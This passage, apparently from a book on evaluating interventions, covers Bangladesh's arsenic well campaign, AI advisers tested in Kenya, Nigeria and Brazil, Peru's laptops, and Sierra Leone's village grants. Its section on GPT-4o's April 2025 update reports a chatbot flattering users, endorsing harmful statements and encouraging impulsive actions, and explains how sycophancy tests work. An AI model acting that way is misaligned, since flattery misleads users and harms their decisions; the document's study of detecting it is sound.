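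Whether the campaign did more good than harm depends heavily on how many adults arsenic kills. Lokuge and colleagues estimated that arsenic caused 0.3% of all illness and early death in Bangladesh, and diarrhoea between 7.2% and 12.1%. If a fifth of the population switched and their risk of diarrhoea rose by 20%, the national toll of diarrhoea would rise by about 4%. That would add 0.3% to 0.5% to the total burden of disease, enough to cancel the benefit even if the campaign had ended arsenic poisoning. But their estimate for arsenic included only diseases strongly linked to it by the evidence available in 2003. If the *JAMA* result is even half right, arsenic's toll is many times larger and the campaign probably prevented more deaths than it caused.

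### What people drank instead

A family with a red well might turn to a neighbour's green well, a distant deep well or a pond. The paint gave no information about germs in any of them. Wu and colleagues examined about 60,000 episodes of childhood diarrhoea in Matlab, another rural area, between 2000 and 2006. Diarrhoea was 26% more likely among children who drank from shallow wells with very little arsenic than among those who drank from shallow wells above the legal limit. This is probably because a layer of fine sediment often covers arsenic-rich water and keeps out surface waste, while low-arsenic shallow water tends to have less protection. A green well could therefore be more dangerous to a toddler than a red one. The evidence is limited, because Matlab had few low-arsenic shallow wells and the researchers had to guess which well many families used.

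Water from deep wells is usually clean when it leaves the pump, but hands and cups can contaminate it on the way home or in storage. *Do Community Water Sources Provide Safe Drinking Water?* (Cocciolo, Ghisolfi and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which new community deep wells reduced people's exposure to arsenic but not to faecal germs.

Deep wells may still help if they are close enough. In *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh*, Goel, Ziade and colleagues (2026) followed 22,744 households in Matlab in 2018 and 2019. Those that used deep wells were 17% less likely to have a child with diarrhoea than those that used shallow ones. Earlier research found that users of deep wells in Matlab walked only about 63 metres on average, and Goel and colleagues suggest that families in Barisal had to walk much farther. This fits the finding that child deaths rose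 most where no deep well was near. The location of a new well can therefore affect whether children survive, and Goel and colleagues report that politics has often decided where wells go, to the advantage of local elites.

The campaign used one rule for all these situations. A well with 60 micrograms of arsenic per litre got the same red paint as one with 600, and a family 20 metres from a deep well got the same advice as a family whose only alternative was a pond. The campaign could have given more specific advice, since people can use more information than a colour. In Araihazar, researchers put the arsenic level on a sign at each well. Huhmann, Harvey and colleagues, in *Changes in arsenic exposure in Araihazar, Bangladesh from 2001 through 2015*, found that people were more likely to switch wells when the number on the sign was higher, even among wells on the same side of the legal limit.

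Buchmann and colleagues go further and suggest that families without another germ-free source nearby should keep using shallow wells, at least for young children. That is reasonable for a slightly contaminated well beside a dirty pond, but it would be risky for a well with several hundred micrograms of arsenic per litre, given the evidence of harm to adults and to children's IQ.

Advice about wells also goes out of date. Eight years after the first tests in Araihazar, only 14% of people in the study were using a well known to exceed the arsenic limit, down from 56%. But 60% were using a well whose arsenic level was unknown, because it was new or had lost its sign. Researchers and the government are now testing a free app, based on more than six million well tests, that shows people the arsenic level and depth of individual wells and where to find a safer one. The app could solve much of the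 problem of uniform advice, but Columbia Mailman School of Public Health does not mention germs in its description of it.

### A flattering version of ChatGPT

*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic assistant may praise a bad business plan or agree with an angry user that a friend is to blame. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Like the tubewell, the updated model was one design for everybody, and OpenAI later conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

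The company intended to make the model more intuitive and helpful. A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

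OpenAI had tested the update much more thoroughly than anyone had tested the wells. Its checks before release covered several areas:

- Automated tests measured skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, as well as personality and general usefulness.
- Safety tests looked mostly for ways a malicious user could do harm, with some questions on sensitive topics such as suicide and health.
- Expert staff spent time talking to the model to judge how it behaved.
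- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and usage with those of other users.

None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but its research on related problems had not become part of the release process. The omission is harder to excuse than the missing arsenic test, because water engineers in the 1970s did not know to look for arsenic.

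The expert staff came closest to finding the problem. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good results from the automated tests and the A/B test, and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest error was trusting the test results over the testers.

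That criticism is persuasive in this case, but OpenAI did not report how often its testers have had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they usually find something slightly off, letting them stop a release whenever they do would block many good ones. When testers have doubts, a sensible response would be to delay the release for a few days and design a test for whatever bothers them.

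The A/B test was especially unsuited to detecting flattery, because people often enjoy it. Suppose a test covers 100,000 conversations, and the new version gets 3,000 more thumbs-up ratings, raising the approval rate by 3 percentage points, but encourages 20 people to stop taking a medicine they need. Those 20 people may have clicked thumbs-up, and the harm happens later, where the company cannot see it.

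*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how users complained soon after the release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says that the model endorsed harmful statements, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model could fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people acted on bad advice, so the damage is unknown.

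### How developers test for sycophancy

After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

In 2026, the usual way to test for sycophancy is to change what the user says while keeping the facts the same. For example, a tester asks a model 200 factual questions, and it gets 170 right. The tester then asks those 170 again, adding each time that the user believes a particular wrong answer. If the model now gives that wrong answer to 34 of them, it has abandoned a correct answer 20% of the time. The tester also needs cases in which the user is right and the model is wrong, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on the first test but be useless in practice.

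Personal advice has no answer key, so testers compare replies. They can describe the same quarrel twice, once from each person's side. A model that tells both people they are entirely in the right is flattering at least one of them. Flattery can also build up over a long conversation, so developers often have one AI model play the user for many turns and another grade the replies. This test is easy to repeat for every update, but the grading model may also favor agreeable answers, so people need to check a sample of its grades.

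These methods would probably have caught the April update, which was flattering enough for users to notice within days. They are less reliable for forms of flattery that nobody has thought to test for, just as standard water tests missed arsenic before they included a check for it.

### Detection and reversal

| | Arsenic in the wells | Diarrhoea after the campaign | Flattery in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
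| Start of large-scale use | 1970s | 1999 | 24 April 2025 |
| First warning | 1983, from a dermatologist in India | By 2003, from researchers who predicted it | Before release, from OpenAI's testers |
| Main response | National campaign from 1999 | Advice to switch still in force in 2019 | New instructions on 27 April, previous version restored from 28 April |

OpenAI reacted quickly partly because users could see the flattery in a single reply and post it online for others to compare. A Bangladeshi family could not taste arsenic, and had no reason to connect a skin disease with a well they had used for ten years. The harm from the campaign was even harder to notice. Children had always died of diarrhoea, so no parent could tell whether a particular child would have lived if the family had kept its old well. The extra deaths became visible only when researchers compared thousands of children.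 Field, Glennerster and Hussam were presenting their work on this question, *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (2014), about 15 years after the campaign began.

OpenAI could also go back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which it knew from experience worked acceptably, so the same correction suited everyone. Everyone used the same AI model, which spread the fault to hundreds of millions of people within two days but also let OpenAI repair it for all of them at once. In Bangladesh, the previous source of water was ponds, which were not a good option to return to. No central office could repair the 1.4 million contaminated wells all at once. Helpers needed a new solution for each place, and somebody had to pay for it and build it.

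Going back to the previous version did not undo decisions that people had made on the model's advice. It also did not necessarily end sycophancy, which OpenAI's staff had been discussing as a risk in GPT-4o before the April update. A model that is only slightly too agreeable would cause fewer complaints and might remain in use for years, making many people's decisions a little worse. Users and expert testers would probably not notice the problem from individual replies, and it would be much more like the arsenic in the wells than the April episode was.

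An AI company is well placed to look for such slow effects because it already assigns users to different versions of a model at random. Weeks or months later, it could ask people in each group how their decisions had turned out. After the April update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help, but people can be satisfied for years with something that is harming them, so the company would also need to ask about outcomes such as lost money, broken relationships and abandoned medical treatment.

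## AI advisers for African businesses, clinics and farms

One Laptop per Child, an American charity founded in 2005, designed a cheap, sturdy computer and urged governments to give one to every schoolchild. Peru, its largest customer, bought more than 800,000. Companies, charities and governments now have similar hopes for the AI advice they offer to shopkeepers, clinic staff and farmers in poor countries. Researchers have run large randomised trials of the laptops and of some AI advisers, so we can compare what the providers delivered with what changed for recipients.

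### Laptops in rural Peru

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) studied 318 rural primary schools about 15 months after a lottery had decided which of them got laptops. In the schools that received laptops, computers per pupil rose from 0.12 to 1.18, and children used computers far more in class and at home. But they scored no better in maths or language than children in the other schools. They showed some signs of better general reasoning, which the researchers treat as inconclusive.

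*Laptops in the Long Run*, by Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, used official records to follow 531 schools until 2019, about ten years after the programme began. This allowed time for effects on children's education that may take longer than fifteen months to appear. Pupils from the laptop schools got no better marks and were no more likely to finish school or go to university, though they knew more about using computers. Their teachers had some training but made little use of the laptops in lessons.

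The programme gave each child a computer, as planned, but did not improve the outcomes that parents and officials cared about, so a ministry that counted only laptops would have reported a success.

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who helped found Microsoft's research laboratory in India, offers a general explanation in *Geek Heresy* (2015). He argues that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions people already have but cannot replace them. Laptops can help a good teacher do more, but a school whose teachers are often absent gains little from them. The Springfield Centre meant the same thing when it called AI a multiplier. If Toyama is right, giving everybody the same tool will widen the gap between people who were doing well and people who were not.

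This claim is too easy to apply after the fact. Whenever a project fails, somebody can say that the recipients or their institutions lacked capacity. A fair test has to measure capacity before anyone gets the technology, then check whether people with more capacity gained more.

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in Kenya that came close to such a test. The 640 participants, recruited through Facebook advertisements, owned small businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and computer shops. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so these were not the poorest people in Kenya. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom to about $340 near the top.

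The researchers surveyed the owners for three months, randomly split them into two equal groups, and surveyed them for two more months. One group got free use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The team had spent four months adapting the adviser to Kenya. If an owner asked how to raise money, for instance, it was meant to suggest family, friends or a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other group got a standard business guide. Earlier research suggests that few people read such guides, but providing one made it less likely that the AI group would report better results simply because they had received something.

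On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profits. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how much the businesses differ, with a margin of error from −0.06 to 0.16. This rules out gains close to the 0.5 or so that other experiments found when AI helped people with writing tasks, but not a benefit as large as that of ordinary business training, which costs hundreds of dollars per person compared with a few dollars for the AI adviser.

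The average combined opposite results for weaker and stronger businesses. Owners whose businesses had been below the median before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than similar owners without it. Those above the median did about 15% better, although chance alone would produce a gain or loss that large about 7 times in 100. The evidence for a difference between the two halves is stronger. The researchers had planned to compare owners by earlier performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT, and the difference by performance remains statistically significant after correcting for all three comparisons.

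Weak businesses often recover and strong ones often slip back with or without help, but this cannot explain the result, because it would have happened equally among the owners who got the guide.

In the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues thought that the weaker businesses lost money because their owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops that explanation. It finds no important difference in the questions or the AI's advice, and suggests instead that the results depended on which suggestions the owners chose to follow. For example, a struggling shopkeeper given five suggestions might cut prices and lose money on every sale, while a more successful one might choose a suggestion that suits the shop.

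The new explanation changes how developers might improve the adviser. If hard questions were the problem, they could teach it to decline them or pass them to a person. But if owners struggle to choose among reasonable suggestions, the adviser might do better to ask how much cash the owner has, recommend one thing, and check a week later how it went. Nobody has shown that this would work. The new explanation is also less certain than the main result, because the lottery decided who got the adviser but not who followed which suggestion.

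The trial supports Toyama's claim that people with more capacity gain more, but a simple multiplier would not explain the losses. A tool that multiplied every owner's profits by 1.1 would add little to small profits, but it would not reduce them. Toyama's broader claim that technology also amplifies poor judgement fits the results better.

Counting conversations would have revealed none of this, since owners in both halves used the adviser. The owners it harmed seemed to be satisfied customers, and the harm was found only by asking about their profits.

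### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o without the patient's name. The tool then shows a coloured signal. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the officer can open. Red interrupts with a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing.

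Penda's staff learned when to show these signals by trying them out. They first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. But by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back. The tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the officer finishes it. The staff also made red warnings rarer, because officers may start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

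Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who did not, 39,849 in all. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. The study's figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits to officers without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. Every officer who had the tool and answered a survey said it had improved their care.

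Patients' own reports differed much less. When Penda called them afterwards, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This gap could easily be due to chance.

One reason to be careful with the error figures is that most of the authors worked for Penda, which built the tool, or OpenAI, which supplied the model. Another is that the physicians judged written notes, which the tool was designed to improve, so better documentation may have looked like better treatment. The measured reductions were larger when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading instead of physicians, at 19% for diagnosis errors and 22% for treatment errors. This gap is one more reason for people to check the grades AI models give other AI models.

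The Gates Foundation then paid for a randomised trial of the tool, run by a team mostly from outside Penda and OpenAI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They gave the tool to 52 officers at random, withheld it from 51, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which of them had seen an officer with the tool. The main measure was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, a missed diagnosis or death.

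Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), a difference that was not statistically significant. These raw percentages are slightly misleading because the lottery assigned officers rather than patients, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the tool may have had no effect.

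The tool again improved the notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But officers could copy its suggestions straight into the record, so some of the improvement may be the AI's writing rather than a change in treatment. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics to feverish patients and diagnosed no more new cases of high blood pressure. Patients were equally satisfied with both groups. The clearest saving was on antibiotics, where average spending fell by about 15 cents per patient, compared with 4 cents for running the model.

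As in the business trial, much depended on what people did with the advice, and good advice often went unused. A panel of Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red warnings and rated about 92% of the AI's advice as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice completely in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28% of cases.

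### Why the trial could not detect a modest benefit

The researchers planned the trial to detect whether the tool halved treatment failures, from 2% of patients to 1%. Few medical tools do that much good, and this one had little chance to because most people who visit such a clinic get better anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researcher Alastair Denniston explains that many of the conditions clear up on their own, so even much better clinical reasoning may change few outcomes.

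Because 98% of patients already avoided treatment failure, the result depended on about 100 failures in each group. Chance can easily change such a number by 10 or 20. Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar results, so when planning the trial the researchers assumed that 9,000 patients would give only as much information as 6,000 unrelated ones. The rough calculation below uses that assumption and a 2% failure rate without AI.

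| True reduction in failures | Expected failures per 4,650 patients with AI (93 without) | Chance that this trial would detect it | Patients needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84 | about 1 in 12 | about 220,000 |
| 25% | 70 | about 1 in 3 | about 32,000 |
| 50% | 47 | about 9 in 10 | about 7,000 |

The trial's best estimate was a reduction of about a quarter, but a trial of this size would miss a true effect that large about two times in three. The trial also could not contradict the earlier study, because even if every treatment failure came from an officer's mistake and the tool prevented 16% of them, it would probably not have detected the effect.

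Hospital admissions and deaths are better measures than treatment failure, but they were even rarer, with 31 among the 9,347 patients in the main analysis. The team considered extending the trial to study them, but decided not to after two outside academics estimated that this could take more than 100,000 patients. Reviewers found no harm that they could trace to the tool, which is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

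Bilal Mateen, a senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering", which is fair. The trial makes a very large short-term benefit unlikely, but leaves open whether the tool prevents a useful number of failures for 4 cents a patient. At the trial's central estimate of 5 failures prevented per 1,000 patients, the model would cost $8 per failure prevented, excluding software, training and support.

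It is also unclear whether other clinics would gain more or less than Penda, which already had electronic records, regular audits and feedback for its staff. An earlier system of simple computer reminders, along with other improvements, had raised Penda's compliance with treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that weaker clinics might benefit more because they have more room to improve. If Toyama is right, they would benefit less, since a clinic with few staff and no laboratory can do little with good advice. A trial in rural public clinics could settle this and would matter much more to most Kenyans than another trial at Penda.

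### What Nigerian farmers valued in digital advice

Nigeria has about one government farm adviser for every 10,000 farmers, according to *Ensuring food security by solving the agricultural information gap*, published by GSMA, the trade association of the world's mobile phone companies. Most farmers would therefore have no adviser without a digital one. On 3 July 2024 the Nigerian company Crop2Cash opened a telephone hotline on which an AI system answers farmers' questions aloud, so farmers can use it without a smartphone or the ability to read.

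The hotline is one of several services the company offers. GSMA's *Cultivating Climate Resilience for Farmers through Digital Technology* (2025) describes weather forecasts by text message, loans for seed and fertiliser, crop insurance, and access to seeds that tolerate drought. British and Swedish aid supported this work from November 2022 to July 2024. The grant ended the month the hotline opened, so the project's results for farmers provide very little evidence about AI.

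In November 2026, the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), which studies farming and hunger in poorer countries, published *Selling more rather than growing more*, an account of how farmers use AI advisers. Contrary to common assumptions, farmers valued help with selling more rather than growing more.

IFPRI has studied Crop2Cash alongside similar companies in Pakistan and Nepal. According to IFPRI's *Private sector led digital agricultural extension for smallholder farmers*, the project compares different services and combinations of them, and examines whether the companies can survive commercially. The comparison is useful because a company that bundles a hotline with loans and a buyer for the crop may otherwise credit the AI with benefits that came from the loans. The project has close links to the service's funders, since Britain's Foreign Office funds the study and GSMA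 is a partner. Even so, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that funders rarely require this kind of evaluation.

The farmers' preference makes economic sense. In the isolated village from the discussion of food aid, farmers sold 70 units of grain at a price of 5 and took in 350. Suppose good advice lets them grow 7 more units at any given price. The price falls to 4.65 and they sell 73.5 units, so their takings drop slightly, to about 342. Residents eat more for less money, but the farmers gain nothing from their better harvest. A new buyer from outside the village would raise the price instead.

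Vota (2026), in *AgriTech That Raises Farmer Incomes?*, similarly concludes that digital farming services in general raised incomes when they brought a second buyer to the farm, because buyers then had to compete on price. A farmer who can sell to only one trader has to accept that trader's price, even with good advice about fertiliser.

But advice about growing crops can also raise profits. *One Size Fits All?* reports a randomised trial in Nigeria of a mobile app that gave rice farmers personalised fertiliser recommendations instead of the same advice for everybody. Households that received only the advice raised their yields by 7% and their profits by 10%. The trial probably included too few farmers for their larger harvests to lower the local price of rice, so profits might rise less if every farmer in an isolated area used the app.

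Farmers' preferences also depend on what they have tried. Researchers in another Nigerian experiment, *Try before you buy*, asked farmers how much they would pay for different kinds of advice. Farmers offered the most for advice about the climate. Those who had received free, tailored advice on soil nutrients for two years were willing to pay more for digital advice, particularly about soil and markets. A survey of new users could therefore underestimate how much they will value advice on growing crops once they have seen it work.

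The people who run these services have often looked at other numbers. *Digital Farmer Services in Nigeria* (2025) criticises the reliance on counts of registered farmers and app downloads, which measure a service's output. PxD, a charity that sends recorded farming advice by phone, measures how much farmers listen. Its *Digital Precision Agricultural Extension (DPAE) platform Nigeria* reports that farmers answer 72% of calls and listen to 82% of each message, so they hear about 59% of what the charity sends. These figures are useful for improving the messages, but a farmer can listen to every word and earn no more at harvest. Helpers have an incentive to prefer such numbers because they are cheap to collect and usually rise.

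### Essay feedback in Brazilian schools

The most encouraging large trial comes from Brazil, and it began with the problem that laptops had not solved in Peru. In 2019 the state of Espírito Santo let economists randomly choose which of 178 public schools would use Letrus, an AI tool that comments on students' essays. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) describes the results from a working paper by Ferman, Lima and Riva. The state sent 8,000 notebook computers to the schools, including those that did not get Letrus, so the trial measured the effect of the software rather than that of the computers.

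In a study of about 19,000 students, Letrus raised scores on the essay in Brazil's university entrance examination by 0.094 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. The gain is small for one student, but nearly twice the typical effect of programmes for students in the last year of school. A more expensive version, in which paid people also graded the essays, did no better than the AI alone. The state bought Letrus for all its final-year public school students only after seeing this result.

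The laptops were a general tool that teachers had to find a use for, while Letrus helped with one task that students already had to practise for an examination. This may explain the different results, although the schools also differed. Officials picked schools for the Letrus trial that were ready for online technology. About 93% of them had broadband, compared with 80% across the state, and only one was rural. The trial therefore doesn't show how Letrus would do in the kind of school that received laptops in Peru.

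Vota contrasts Brazil's order of events with the Gates Foundation's. In September 2026 the foundation pledged about $400 million for AI in schools before comparable results existed for the tools it had praised. Bill Gates argues that moving from a pilot to wide use could take much less time than with earlier technologies, and the foundation's chief executive says its education work is still fairly small. If the tools work, a delay means students go without the benefits for longer. But Brazil's trial took one school year, and a funder can test a programme while expanding it if it chooses the first schools by lottery.

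### Testing a technology that keeps changing

All the AI models in these trials are now old. The Kenyan entrepreneurs used GPT-4 in 2023, and Letrus dates from before modern chatbots. The Penda trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, which newer models had overtaken by the time the journal accepted the results in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues therefore ask readers to treat their findings as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed measure of what AI can do.

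Randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of AI are multiplying. In *AI RCTs Are Booming*, written for the Center for Global Development, a research institute, Wani (2026) argues that these trials will have to evolve to be useful to policymakers, because the technology is changing fast and more and more people already use it.

The benefits of an AI adviser are harder to measure when people in the comparison group already use chatbots. In 2023 the researchers in Kenya could avoid mentioning AI to the owners who got the business guide, but today many of those owners would have a chatbot on their phones. Suppose an adviser raises profits by 10%, and half of the comparison group already uses something just as good. The trial would then measure a gain of about 5%, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. The smaller figure measures what the new adviser adds to what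 people already have, which a funder should want to know before paying for it. It understates the value of AI advice compared with none.

Because models improve so quickly, developers can easily respond to any disappointing trial by saying that the next model will be better. Sometimes they are right. A better model would probably have given less of the unsafe advice that reviewers found in about 4% of Penda's red warnings. It might also have persuaded officers to follow good advice more often by explaining its reasons more convincingly.

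Other obstacles have less to do with the model. Most clinic patients will still recover without help, and a farmer with one buyer will still have to accept that buyer's price. The newest model is also not always the most useful. Penda found that officers needed answers quickly, while still deciding what to do, so it valued speed over the extra accuracy of models that reason for longer. Developers who want to dismiss an old result should therefore say which step has improved. In Penda's case, for example, they could show, without waiting for another large trial, that officers now act on more of the correct warnings.

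Trials can also be designed to keep up with new models. AI Consult can run on any general model, so Penda could keep a group of officers without the tool and update the model for the others as better ones appear, producing a series of comparisons instead of one that is out of date on publication. Withholding the tool would become harder to justify, however, once the evidence showed that it helped patients. PxD runs continuous experiments of this type in Nigeria, randomly assigning users to different versions of its service. These experiments can quickly measure whether farmers answer the phone, but measuring whether they earn more still requires waiting for the harvest.

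A trial registered as *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages in northern Nigeria. Its AI adviser is designed to tell farmers how much the return on an investment such as fertiliser might vary, instead of giving them a single recommendation. Whether this helps farmers make better choices will remain a relevant question whichever model is in use. If it does, the same approach could also help in Kenya, where the business owners who could least afford a mistake had to choose from a list of suggestions by themselves.

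## Village committees in Sierra Leone and public input to AI models

The farmers, clinic staff and business owners in the trials of AI advisers had little say in the advisers' design. In the eight AI deployments that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied, practitioners who worked with the users told the engineers what those users needed. Aid agencies have gone further since the 1990s by giving money to many thousands of villages and letting the residents decide what to build. AI developers have begun to ask the public how their models should behave, and trials of the village programs give some idea of what such consultation can achieve.

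### Why aid agencies turned to participation

In the 1960s aid agencies favoured large projects planned by central governments. *Radical Decentralization* (Casey 2018), a review of the evidence, attributes the popularity of local participation in the 1990s to disillusionment with this approach. Donors had already tried local participation in the 1950s and 1960s by funding village cooperatives, but lost interest when most of them failed.

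Supporters of participation claimed that residents know what their village lacks, so they would choose more useful projects than a distant official would and take better care of them. They also made a separate political claim, that women, young people and the poor would gain experience and confidence by taking part and would keep their influence after the funding ended.

The World Bank (2012) estimated that it had spent $85 billion on local participatory projects over ten years. Yet the Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that aid agencies were unsure what participation meant, what it could achieve and how to support it.

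*Community-driven development* is a form of participation in which residents control the money. An agency offers a village a grant and sends a facilitator to organise meetings and train people. The residents form a committee, discuss what they need, and choose a project by vote or general agreement. The committee then buys materials, hires workers and keeps the accounts. A village with a $5,000 grant might consider a well, a school roof and a grain store, vote for the well, and appoint three residents to sign for the money.

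### A trial in 236 villages

Sierra Leone's civil war lasted from 1991 to 2002. Chiefs, who served for life, largely controlled the villages and had long excluded women and young men from decisions. Some researchers think resentment of this system contributed to the war. After the war, the government started a project called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), funded mostly by the World Bank.

Each GoBifo facilitator covered six villages, living in one and spending about a day a week in each of the others. Over three and a half years, every village got roughly six months of in-person help. The project required one of the three signatories on the village bank account to be a woman, and it released each instalment of the grant only after seeing evidence that women and young people were involved. The grants came to $4,667 per village, or about $100 per household. Residents spent 43% of the money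 on shared facilities such as latrines and community centres, 26% on farming, 17% on job training and small businesses, and the rest on livestock and fishing.

In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011) compared 118 villages that a lottery had put in the project with 118 that got nothing. They surveyed 2,832 households in 2005 and returned in 2009. Before the project began, they agreed with its staff on the areas it might improve. This mattered because they measured 318 outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, about 16 of those would appear to change by chance alone, and researchers who chose their measures afterwards could have supported almost any conclusion.

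The villages got useful facilities. They were 21 percentage points more likely than the comparison villages to have a working latrine, 24 points more likely to have a community centre, and 17.5 points more likely to have a post for a traditional midwife. They also had about 30% more small traders. The researchers found no effect on household income, which is hard to measure among people who eat much of what they grow.

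GoBifo hardly changed who made decisions. To test this, Casey and colleagues gave every village real decisions to make after the project had ended. In one test, each village received six vouchers for building materials, each worth about $17 if the residents added $33 of their own. Sixty-two GoBifo villages used the vouchers, compared with 64 of the villages that had never had the project. If GoBifo had taught people to organise, more of its villages should have used them.

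In another test, visiting staff offered each village a choice between a carton of batteries and bags of salt, then stood back and watched the discussion. On average, about 25 women came to a meeting and two of them spoke. Men were twice as likely as women to speak, the same as before the project. In two villages the chief chose in less than a minute without consulting anyone.

The project created many new committees but did little to change who served on committees. By 2009, 86% of GoBifo villages had a development committee, compared with 46% of the others. Women made up 21% of committee members in both groups, and chiefs or elders chaired about half of the committees. The one clear difference was that women were treasurers in 57% of GoBifo's committees and 31% of the others.

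Casey and colleagues leave open the possibility that outsiders can change who holds power, and point to India, where the law reserves the leadership of some village councils for women. Voters there became less biased against female candidates within a few years. A woman who leads an Indian council controls a public budget, whereas GoBifo asked chiefs to include women without reducing the chiefs' own power.

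The trial therefore supports the practical claim for participation better than the political one, but it cannot show how many of the new latrines were due to the meetings, because the comparison villages got neither money nor meetings. GoBifo spent about $590,000 on training and facilitation, enough for 126 more village grants. Without the facilitators, though, more of the money might have gone missing. When the researchers checked 273 payments, residents could not confirm 13.5% of them, but the project produced signed vouchers for all of those.

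### The villages eleven years after the project began

In 2016 researchers went back to all 236 villages. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2021), in *Long Run Effects of Aid*, found that about two-thirds of the combined gain in committees, public facilities and local trade had lasted. The facilities showed no measurable decline. This is a good record for an aid project. By contrast, nearly half of the wells one European donor paid for in Kenya stopped working within ten years.

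Villages now also governed themselves slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. On a typical measure, that would move an average village from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. Casey and colleagues consider the effect too small to matter much in practice. An improvement this small does not support the argument that local power just needed more time to shift.

However, GoBifo did not completely stop in 2009. It gave 60 of the villages about another $1,300 each, and its staff stayed on the government payroll. The second phase cost nearly $3 million, compared with about $2 million for the first. The lasting gains may partly reflect this later help, so they do not prove that a single grant and a few years of meetings would be enough.

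Before looking at the new data, the researchers asked 126 experts to predict the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone expected the project to improve local institutions by about 0.25 standard deviations, roughly four times the actual effect. Many academics expected no effect at all. The experts also predicted that 42% of villages would enter a competition for $2,500 grants, and one thought the sum was too small for most villages to bother. In fact 98% entered, so even people who knew these villages well had misjudged what residents would think worth their time.

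Results elsewhere have been weaker. Casey's review pools trials in Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia and Sierra Leone. On average, community-driven development improved public facilities by 0.12 standard deviations and economic welfare by about 0.06. The Congolese programme had no detectable effect on either, and its grants were only roughly $1 per person per year in its first phase. Casey led the Sierra Leone trial, which had the strongest results of the four, but public facilities also improved in the large Afghan trial.

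### Elite capture and Afghanistan's secret ballots

*Elite capture* happens when locally powerful people take control of a programme or consultation and use it for their own ends. For example, a headman might have a public well dug beside his house, or a landlord might speak for all his tenants at a meeting.

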